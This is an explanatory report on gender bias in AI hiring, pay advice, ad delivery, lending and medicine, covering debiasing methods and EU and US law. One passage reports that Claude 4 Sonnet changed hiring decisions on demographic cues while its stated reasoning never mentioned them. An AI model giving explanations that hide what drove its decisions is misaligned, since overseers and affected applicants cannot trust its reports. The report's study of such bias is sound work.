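Employers also use products that combine a model with other software and recruiters' decisions. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, explain that independent researchers rarely get access to these products. In their earlier paper, they mention one audit, done with the developer's cooperation, that found no unfair effect, but the audit's assumptions make its result hard to apply elsewhere. Kaya and Bogers's study of Danish vacancies is unusual because it uses real searches.

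In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers, according to Gao and colleagues. The case may reveal more about the tools, but the ruling doesn't establish that they are biased.

### Pay

A model that favours women for a job may still suggest paying them less. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models, in separate conversations, whether to hire a candidate and what salary to offer. All the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. Across all industries the gap was less than three cents on the dollar, but it was largest for consulting jobs, where Mistral, under one set of instructions, offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men.

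Keita and colleagues found a gap of similar size. They made female and male versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary, acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate for the male versions was higher in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, which chose women slightly more often in *Fragile preferences*, estimated $899 more for the male versions when acting as an ordinary recruiter.

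Their versions differed in more than gender, though. A woman might be described as "empathetic" and a "people manager", while a man with the same work history was "decisive" and a "technical lead". The researchers therefore repeated the test with four models on 300 CVs with identical descriptions, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three models still gave the male version a higher estimate when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Where gender alone had a measurable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the stereotyped descriptions accounted for the rest.

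Applicants also ask chatbots what salary to request. Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of testing whether a model treats users differently according to their stated identity. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, the bias was negligible when models answered benchmark questions and strongest when they gave salary negotiation advice. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model suggested that a woman ask for $280,000 and that a man in the same position ask for $400,000. That was an extreme case, but a user who saw only one answer could not tell that the other was different.

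*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* tested four versions of ChatGPT and found significant gender gaps in the salaries suggested by all of them. However, the suggested salary usually changed more with the applicant's university or subject, the version of ChatGPT, and whether the employee or the employer was asking. A small gap can still cost a woman money for years if later raises are percentages of her starting salary.

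### Who sees the job advert

Software can affect a woman's chances of getting a job before she applies. In 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published a field test of an advert for careers in science and technology. The wording was gender-neutral, but as *Who Gets the Callback?* notes, Facebook showed the advert disproportionately to men.

Lambrecht and Tucker found that the explanation was the price of advertising space, rather than the system having learned from past behaviour that women weren't interested in such jobs. Advertisers bid against one another for each person's attention, and young women are expensive to reach because many companies want to sell to them. If it costs one cent to show an advert to a man and two cents to show it to a woman, a budget of $100 would buy 10,000 views by men or 5,000 by women. Software designed to get the most views for the money will therefore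 show the advert mostly to men.

Women who saw the advert were at least as likely as men to click on it, which counts against the idea that they lacked interest. If price is the cause, collecting more data on women wouldn't help. The advertiser would need to set aside part of the budget to reach women, or the platform would need to aim for something other than the lowest cost.

Other job systems do use gender directly. *Who Gets the Callback?* also cites a study of Chinese job boards that found systematic differences between the jobs suggested to women and men by recommendation systems that took users' gender as an input.

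### Credit and the removal of gender

A lender's model learns from past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. If the lender has mostly served men, its data contain few women. The data also leave out the women it turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The women who got loans may be unusual, for example because they met a stricter standard.

Removing gender from the data to make a model fair can make matters worse for women. Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. Among people with short credit histories, 12% of men and 6% of women default. A model given only the length of each person's history will predict the average default rate for everyone with a short one, and that average depends on the proportion of men and women among past borrowers.

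| Women's share of past borrowers with short histories | Predicted risk without gender | Women with short histories | Men with short histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4% | Rejected | Rejected |
| 20% | 10.8% | Rejected | Rejected |
| 50% | 9.0% | Accepted | Accepted |
| Any share, with gender in the model | 6% for women, 12% for men | Accepted | Rejected |

When most past borrowers were men, a lending model predicts whether women will repay based mainly on how men repaid. Including gender as an input corrects the predictions for women, but a man and a woman with the same credit history then get different results, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

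In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and colleagues used a large public dataset from an international online lender to train models under different rules about whether a lender could collect or use gender. Rules that prohibited using gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced the lender's profit.

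In simple statistical models, the cause was the one given in the table, since other facts stood in for gender when it was removed. In more complex machine-learning models, removing gender changed which facts the training process selected and combined. The complex models were less discriminatory overall, more accurate and more profitable.

This was a simulation, and the result depends on the borrowers. Including gender helps the simulated women because they repay more reliably than men with the same history. If women's records looked worse, perhaps because banks had given them more expensive loans, a model that included gender would lower their scores. Gao and colleagues also cite a study of American credit markets in which machine learning improved predictions but increased the differences between racial groups.

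Lenders could now use a language model instead. Most of Havinga's decision models slightly favoured women, but the loans were hypothetical, so there were no repayments to check the answers against. A lender can only find out whether the women it usually rejects would repay by lending to some of them.

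## Correcting the data, the training and the outputs

The earliest way to correct a bias is to collect the data the model lacks. A lender, for example, can give loans to some of the women it would usually reject. Developers can also change how a model trains, or adjust the finished model or its outputs. In medicine, the evidence on all these remedies comes from old records. None of the 467 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed followed new patients, and 200 identified a bias without offering a way to reduce it.

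### More records, resampling and swapped sentences

Collecting more women's records is usually slow and expensive, but it adds information that no later step can supply. It helps most when the training data includes too few women for a model to learn a pattern, and it does not correct wrong labels. A dataset of 800 men and 200 women would need 600 more women to reach an even split.

Resampling can balance a dataset of 800 men and 200 women without adding new patients. The developer can drop 600 of the men, which discards most of the data, or use each woman's record four times, which adds no information and makes it easier for the model to memorise details specific to those 200 women.

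With text, developers can write the missing sentences themselves. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped:

- Original: "The engineer said that he had finished his report."
- Copy: "The engineer said that she had finished her report."

In the invented corpus described earlier, 90 sentences about engineers used "he" and 10 used "she". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped would give 100 of both, and the same would be true for nurses and bakers. Tripling the sentences about women left engineers linked to men, but swapping removes both that link and the shortage of sentences about women. However, swapping also doubles the amount of text, and the text no longer shows who actually does which job.

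Carelessly swapping gendered words produces nonsense, such as turning "Henry VIII divorced his first wife" into "Henry VIII divorced her first husband". The swap also has to fit the grammar, because "his" can become "her" or "hers". Nadkarni and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, to tell "his book" from "the book was his". Their swap still changed the pronouns of everyone in a document that mentioned the job, including people who didn't do it.

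Swapping greatly reduced the bias that Hossain and colleagues measured. Their score for "his" and "her" fell from 2.51 to 0.36 in the smaller BERT model, and their score for "male" and "female" fell from 1.82 to 0.10 in the larger one, with no loss of performance on other tasks. The score depends on which gendered word the model predicts in a sentence about a job. The swapped text trains the model on a very similar task, so bias could fall much less in other uses.

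How much text a swap changes also depends on the list of words. The nouns that Muller and colleagues counted, such as "man" and "mother", appeared in only 9.4% of their English documents from Common Crawl. Nearly half of the documents in another sample contained a masculine pronoun, so a developer who swapped only the nouns would leave most gendered text unchanged.

### Balanced data, skewed models

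Balancing a dataset doesn't always make a model's answers less skewed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using COCO, the collection of everyday photographs described earlier, and imSitu, which contains pictures of activities. Their models had to name the objects or the activity in a picture, but not the person's gender.

The researchers measured how much the model's answers revealed about gender. They gave a second program, called an attacker, only the labels for a picture, such as "plate", and had it predict whether the person pictured was a woman or a man. Random guessing would be right half the time. The attacker was right 67.7% of the time with COCO's correct labels, partly because plates appear more often with women, and 70.5% of the time with the model's answers.

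Inaccurate answers should reveal less about gender, so the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until they were no more accurate than the model's answers. The attacker's success with those labels fell to 60.5%, about ten points lower than with the model's answers, and the researchers counted this difference as bias amplification. They then discarded pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men, and trained new models.

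| | COCO, all pictures | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all pictures | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Attacker's success with correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Attacker's success with the model's answers | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Model's accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

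Balancing the data left the amplification of bias almost unchanged and made the models less accurate. Wang and colleagues attributed the remaining amplification to unlabelled features. For example, women and men might cook equally often in the pictures, while children appear more often with women across the whole collection. If children also tend to appear in cooking scenes, the model can treat a child as a sign of cooking and label too many women as cooks.

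Balancing the data reduced how much the model's answers revealed about gender, by seven points in COCO and two in imSitu. Some of the amplification may come from the method, because the attacker received the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels, which contain less information.

The newer medical tests described earlier also show that balancing the data is unreliable. Balancing worked most clearly in the 2020 chest X-ray experiment, which compared balanced data with data that contained few or no women.

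### Changing what training minimises

Reweighting leaves the data alone and counts errors on women more heavily. If women are 20% of the records, multiplying the loss on each woman's record by four gives the two sexes equal influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is worse off. With *a* again standing for women's share of the data, the quantities to minimise are:

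- ordinary training: *a* · *L*(women) + (1 − *a*) · *L*(men)
- reweighting: ½ *L*(women) + ½ *L*(men)
- group DRO: the larger of *L*(women) and *L*(men)

The table applies these rules to four imaginary models, where the loss is the error rate and women make up 20% of the data. Bold marks the lowest figure in each of the last three columns.

| Model | Error, women | Error, men | Ordinary average | Reweighted average | Worse group |
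|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4% | **9.2%** | 17% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 12% | **15%** | 20% |
| C | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | **18%** |
| D | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Ordinary training would lead to A, reweighting to B and group DRO to C. Moving from B to C improves the result for women by two points and worsens it for men by eight, which may or may not be worth it. In the blood-test example, group DRO would lead to the cutoff that gives both sexes a 15% error rate, whatever the share of women in the data.

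Group DRO can fail when a very large model fits every training example, because neither group then has any loss left to reduce, yet the model may still do worse on women outside the training data than on men outside it. It can also fail when women's labels contain more mistakes than men's. Women's loss will then stay high whatever the model learns, so training may keep reducing accuracy on men for almost no benefit.

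Model D has no gap between women and men, so a developer who looked only at the gap would rate it as highly as C. But compared with A, it is no better for women and makes 26 more errors per hundred men. This is levelling down, in which a gap closes because the group that was better served gets worse results. The Alzheimer's models described earlier missed a smaller share of ill women than of ill men. A developer could equalise those rates without helping any men by raising the cutoff for women until the models missed the same share of both groups.

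Levelling down is easy to overlook. Of the 435 papers comparing groups in the review by Liu and colleagues, 346 measured whether a model performs equally well for each group. Such measures can't distinguish C from D unless researchers also report each group's results. Levelling down isn't inevitable, though. Correcting the breathing-sound model described earlier reduced the share of missed cases in both sexes.

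Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training than with balancing. A second network, the critic, tries to guess the person's gender from the main model's internal representation of a picture. The main model trains to minimise

*L*(task) − λ · *L*(critic),

which rewards it for naming the objects correctly and for leaving the critic with nothing to go on. The number λ sets how much weight the second aim gets. Amplification fell from 9.9 points to 4.6 in COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 in imSitu, at a cost of one to two points of accuracy. Covering the people in COCO with black boxes cut amplification to 5.3 points but cost 12 points of accuracy. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) calls such efforts "fairness through blindness" and examines how far anyone can really remove gender from pictures.

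### Separate cutoffs and fairness prompts

After training a model, a developer can still set a different cutoff for each sex. In the blood-test example, this removed nearly all the extra errors on women. The system then needs each patient's sex as an input, and the developer needs data from enough ill women to set the women's cutoff accurately.

Suppose a developer wants a cutoff that misses 10% of ill women and has scores for 20 of them. A cutoff at the third-lowest score misses two of the 20, but it could plausibly miss anywhere from 3% to 32% of other ill women. With scores for 200 ill women, the range narrows to about 7% to 15%. A separate model for women needs even more data and, as earlier examples showed, can be less accurate than a shared one.

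Gerszberg and colleagues tried two easy changes to their hiring prompts. They added a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, and they asked the models to give reasons. Neither change reliably reduced the gender gaps. The largest pay gap they found, Mistral's in consulting, came from a prompt that included the diversity statement. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, whatever the candidate's gender.

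Their bias score was based on p-values, so in a large test a tiny gap could score almost as high as a huge one. The prompts might therefore have narrowed some gaps without improving the score. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts that drew attention to gender changed models' bias scores and sometimes reversed them. It warns that a model may be following the prompt without having become less biased.

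Fairness prompts can also fail in a realistic test after succeeding in a simple one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the experiment with realistic hiring details that Keita and colleagues cited. It used real IT workers' CVs and four different instructions against bias. The instructions brought bias close to zero when there was little other context.

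The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That produced the gaps of up to 12 percentage points mentioned earlier, though the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic cues changed, and race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. In one case, it accepted a Black woman despite the format of her CV and her background in government work, but rejected a white man with the same CV partly because of that format and background.

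### Editing the gender direction

Researchers can alter the numbers that represent gender in a model instead of instructing the model to ignore it. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found the direction in a set of word vectors that separates words such as "he" and "she". They removed the component along that direction from every word that should be gender-neutral, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

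*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that editing the vectors this way mostly hid the bias. The study took the 500 words that had leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female, and used a program with no gender labels to sort their edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so a classifier that screens CVs could still learn to prefer one cluster. A method that tried to separate out gender during training did no better at hiding it from a classifier, which recovered the original lean for 96.5% of words.

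Karvonen and Marks applied a gentler edit inside language models. At each layer, they averaged the model's internal vectors for texts about women and for texts about men, and used the scaled difference as a gender direction *u*. They then replaced each vector *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*,

where *b* is the midpoint between the two averages along *u*. If texts about women averaged 3 in that direction and texts about men averaged 1, the edit would set every vector to 2. The researchers did the same for race.

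In four open models, the edit cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, even with the realistic details. The gender direction came from a separate set of artificial examples, so the edit worked on text unlike those examples. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also changed the overall acceptance rates of some models. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attributed such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Even if the model had 12-point gaps for both race and gender, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would lift the average by only about 12 points. An employer would need to check who the extra candidates were. Employers who can use a commercial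 model only through its maker's service usually can't make such an edit.

The two results don't conflict, because Karvonen and Marks were trying to change decisions without erasing everything the model had learned about gender. But fair decisions in one test may not last. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which also used a hiring task, found that tests of behaviour often understate the bias inside a model. Edits could also make search models return less relevant results, because some of the components that carry gender also match search terms, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026).

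In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) erased gender more thoroughly. They trained one network to compress a biography's representation into a version that reveals nothing about gender, and a second to rebuild the original from that version when also given the gender. With BERT, a classifier could then guess gender only about 56% of the time, roughly the chance level, while another could pick the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, accuracy on profession was 61% at the same level of erasure.

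The mathematical guarantee for erasing gender from a representation assumes that gender is unrelated to all the information worth keeping, which is false for real biographies. If a representation shows that someone is a nurse, and 87% of nurses are women, then that person is probably a woman. Erasing gender completely would therefore require removing some of the information about the job.

### Data made by models

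Synthetic data can fill gaps in real records. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) explains that a generator trained on unfair data can produce fairer data if developers constrain it to meet a chosen definition of fairness. But records generated from the 142 women in the liver data would contain no new facts about other women, because they would only repeat or blend what is in those 142 records and the assumptions built into the generator.

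Model output also enters training data by accident, when people post it online and a crawler collects it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate the effect with pictures of women in healthcare. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing visible distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label will label them all nurses. If half of each new batch of pictures has the model's labels and half has correct human labels, the share of the dataset labeled "nurse" will climb from 67% toward 83%.

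A model that instead labels a random two-thirds of the women as nurses keeps the share at 67%, but it makes more mistakes about individuals. Random labels would be right for 56% of the women, compared with 67% if every woman got the most likely label.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far such a loop can go. Suppose each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with the model's, and that a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. The model's bias then never moves further from the original human data than

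δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

If δ is two percentage points, the limit is four points when people supply half of the new labels and 20 points when they supply a tenth. The loop therefore stays stable as long as people keep supplying a reasonable share of the labels and each model copies its data closely. The proof also assumes that the kinds of pictures people post don't change. Even a stable loop only keeps the bias close to that of the human data, which may already be skewed.

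In 2024, Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot tracked such loops over many generations of models. They found that minority groups could lose representation even when the first dataset was unbiased. They also suggested that developers could use the same loops to correct past discrimination, by choosing training examples for that purpose.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on short professional biographies written by humans, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. Their gap score measures how differently the model recognises the professions of women and men. When each synthetic biography began with the opening words of a real one, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4.

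When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. The gap seems to have narrowed because the model got worse overall, rather than fairer. Its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU score had fallen to 25%, the level of random guessing.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness worsens before the usual signs of damage appear. One of those signs is how well the model predicts text, which improved in every round. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. Earlier research they cite found that keeping enough human data in the training set can prevent or limit the general decline in quality.

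### How many women a test needs

A developer can't tell whether any of these remedies worked without separate results for women and men, and those results need enough people behind them. Let *p*ʷ and *p*ᵐ be the shares of ill women and ill men that a model misses. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*ʷ(1 − *p*ʷ) + *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*ᵐ)] / (*p*ʷ − *p*ᵐ)²

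ill women, and the same number of ill men. If the model misses 15% of ill women and 10% of ill men, this gives

7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 683.

Only women who are ill count toward that number, because the test measures how often the model misses the illness. If one woman in ten is ill, the test set needs about 6,800 women. The table gives rounded figures for other gaps, assuming the model misses 10% of ill men.

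| Ill women missed | Ill women needed | All women needed, if one in ten is ill |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3,840 | 38,400 |
| 15% | 680 | 6,800 |
| 20% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 60 | 600 |

Adding men to a test set does little to make up for a shortage of women. If 80% of the ill people in the set are men, detecting the gap between 15% and 10% takes about 470 ill women and 1,880 ill men. Even with an unlimited number of men, it would take 400 ill women. A test with 60 ill people of each sex would detect that gap about 13% of the time, so a developer who found no significant difference would learn almost nothing about whether the model was fair to women.

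## Legal duties on training data and automated decisions

Two kinds of legal duty apply to gender bias in AI. The first covers training data and requires developers to check, for example, whether a dataset includes enough women. A heart-attack detector trained almost entirely on men could breach this duty before any patient used it. The second covers outcomes and forbids employers, lenders and platforms from unlawfully discriminating against people because of their sex. A system that places job adverts could breach it even with perfect training data, for instance by showing fewer adverts to women because women cost more to reach.

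Carmo reports in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* that 24 of 138 countries referred to gender in their national AI strategies, and that 18 included substantive measures. These strategies are not laws, however, and ordinary equality law may still cover AI in the other 114 countries.

### What the European Union requires of training data

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the rules on their data as amended in July 2026, which require the data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors".

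Article 10 sets no minimum share of women. The data should reflect the people the system is meant for, so the data for a heart-attack detector should match the patients it will be used on and need not be half female. It is less clear whether matching those patients is enough. The formula described earlier put women's ideal share of training data on acute coronary syndrome above their share of patients, and Suresh and Guttag's example dataset had too few pregnant patients even though it included them in the right proportion. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for a regulator to ask for more than a proportional share.

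Other parts of Article 10 address faults that counting the women in a dataset would not reveal. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, which should make them question whether a recorded diagnosis is a good stand-in for a disease. They must also look for harmful biases and gaps in the data and address any they find. The act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the same standard to labels. Records that list women with missed heart attacks as healthy would therefore be a problem even in a dataset with equal numbers of women and men.

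These rules don't cover a general-purpose chatbot as such. Its maker has to document the training data but doesn't have to show that women are well represented in it. If another company builds a CV screener on the same model, it is unclear how far Article 10 applies to the web text the model was originally trained on.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A developer can't compare a system's results for Black and white women without knowing which women are Black, and EU law tightly restricts the use of such information. *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out an exception, which replaced a similar one in Article 10. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, record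 why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. They may then have to collect it again to test the next version.

Sex is not on the list of sensitive categories, which includes health, ethnicity and sexual orientation. A lender can therefore compare its results for women and men without using the exception, though ordinary data protection rules still apply. The maker of a diagnostic tool would usually need the exception, because comparing the tool's results for women and men requires health data.

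The 2026 amendments extended the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, but expressly imposed no duty on them to test for bias. According to the law firm Cooley, an earlier proposal would have loosened the "strictly necessary" condition, but legislators restored it.

### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

Developers don't have to comply with Article 10 yet. According to Cooley, the duties for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in medical devices and some other regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, attributes them to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The exception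 for sensitive data already applies, so developers can start testing.

Systems on the market before the relevant date do not have to meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly. In November 2027, a company could launch a CV screener trained on almost no women's CVs and sell it unchanged for years.

### Equality law and Facebook's job adverts

European equality law already covers decisions made with AI. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their sex. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm or that poor training data caused it.

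Two national equality bodies have applied these ideas to Facebook. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute thought Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

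France's Defender of Rights decided on 10 October 2025 that the system treated users differently because of their gender and that this was indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender gave Meta three months to report what it would do, according to a longer version of the story on LexisNexis. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. Neither body can force a company to comply, so their decisions mainly serve to put pressure on companies and support later court cases.

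Equality law can also prevent a correction that would help women. In the earlier lending example, giving the model each borrower's gender let women with short credit histories get loans they would otherwise have missed. American law forbids lenders from using a borrower's sex this way. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice likewise ruled against insurance premiums that differed by sex, although young women had often paid less than young men for car insurance.

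### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating someone differently because of a trait such as sex, for example by using a tool programmed to deduct points from women. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that excludes a larger share of one group. A tool that marked down career breaks might have this effect.

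In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs equally well. This last step could matter a great deal for AI, because models trained on the same records can have very different gaps between women and men, as Straw and Wu's tests of liver-disease models showed.

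The 80% rule of thumb mentioned earlier is called the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a quick check for the first step. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. These invented cases show how the rule works and where it misleads.

| Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's | Passes the check? | Could chance easily explain the gap? |
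|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 75% | No | No |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% | No | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,600 of 10,000 | 92% | Yes | No |
| 990 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 81% | Yes | No |

In the last case, the tool rejects 200 women and 10 men and still passes. But under the federal guidelines, a smaller gap can also count as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant.

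In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment law, then moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. Applicants can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into that law in 1991. But without an agency's help, few could collect the thousands of records needed to detect a small gap.

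### New York, Colorado and Connecticut

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can report that one group is selected at 60% of the rate of another and keep using the tool, though the figure might help an applicant who sues. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day per violation. In December 2025, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies for which the city had found one.

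Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists the duties that remain. Developers must tell their customers which categories of training data they used, as far as they know. Companies must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. The person can then correct factual errors and ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable.

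The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and can't simply defer to the software. This would help a woman whose illnesses were missing from an AI-written summary, because the reviewer would have to consider her original notes. However, the law excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for a human. If that exclusion covered a care service's summariser, she would have no right to the review, even though the summary could have changed the decision.

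The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the state agreed not to enforce that law or its replacement until after a court ruling. Enforcement was still suspended in October, as Mills (2026) noted in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a federal proposal in July that still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it.

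Connecticut chose a simpler rule based on outcomes. Since 1 October 2026, employers there have not been able to defend themselves against discrimination claims by pointing to their use of AI, according to Mills.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. The plaintiffs now also want to represent groups of applicants who allege sex discrimination. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

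Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November in which Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. The company argues that it is only a software vendor, that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the age claim. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

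That comparison is weak evidence either way. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so a tool's bias would show up as different success rates between groups, not in the kinds of outcome people report. But the records Workday handed over contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age or give an opinion on cause. A legal duty based on outcomes is hard to enforce without records of the trait in question.

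The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### Medical devices

US regulators recommend reporting results by sex but generally don't require it. In 2014, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised device makers to enrol women in proportion to their share of patients and to analyse results by sex. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended describing how well the data represent the intended patients and reporting performance for subgroups, including by sex. Such guidance isn't binding, and Colorado's new law won't fill the gap because it exempts FDA-regulated devices and most healthcare organisations from most of its requirements.

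The EU's device rules require clinical study plans to address how representative the participants are. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require the instructions for a high-risk device to state, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. The act doesn't name sex as one of those groups, so a manufacturer could argue that a breakdown by age is enough. The 2026 amendments also let the Commission limit some of the act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

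### Cost and the risk of favouring one sex

Businesses object that such rules are expensive and vague. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared Colorado's first law would lead companies to avoid the state. Even the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that it was "pretty aggressive". The US Chamber of Commerce has similar complaints about the draft rules for the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that the state had published no figures on compliance costs, and asked for at least 12 months to prepare after the final rules appear.

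Testing costs money. As calculated earlier, detecting even a five-point gap in the rate of missed illness can require data from hundreds of women with the illness, which a small developer may struggle to find. But without cost figures, nobody can judge whether the burden is too high.

Consumer groups think Colorado has already conceded too much. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, points out that the new law exempts many of the industries likely to use these systems and does not let individuals sue under it. People can still bring claims under existing discrimination law, but they must first suspect that something went wrong.

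A second objection is that the rules push companies to favour one sex. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that Colorado's original ban might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. Disparate-impact rules do create this incentive. An employer afraid of a lawsuit might choose a less accurate tool because it selects women and men at similar rates.

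Since 1991, American law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests or setting different cutoffs by sex, so they can't meet the four-fifths rule by lowering the passing score for women. The law also protects men, and in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. An employer whose language model consistently favoured women could therefore face a claim from the men it rejected. Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't require equal selection rates.

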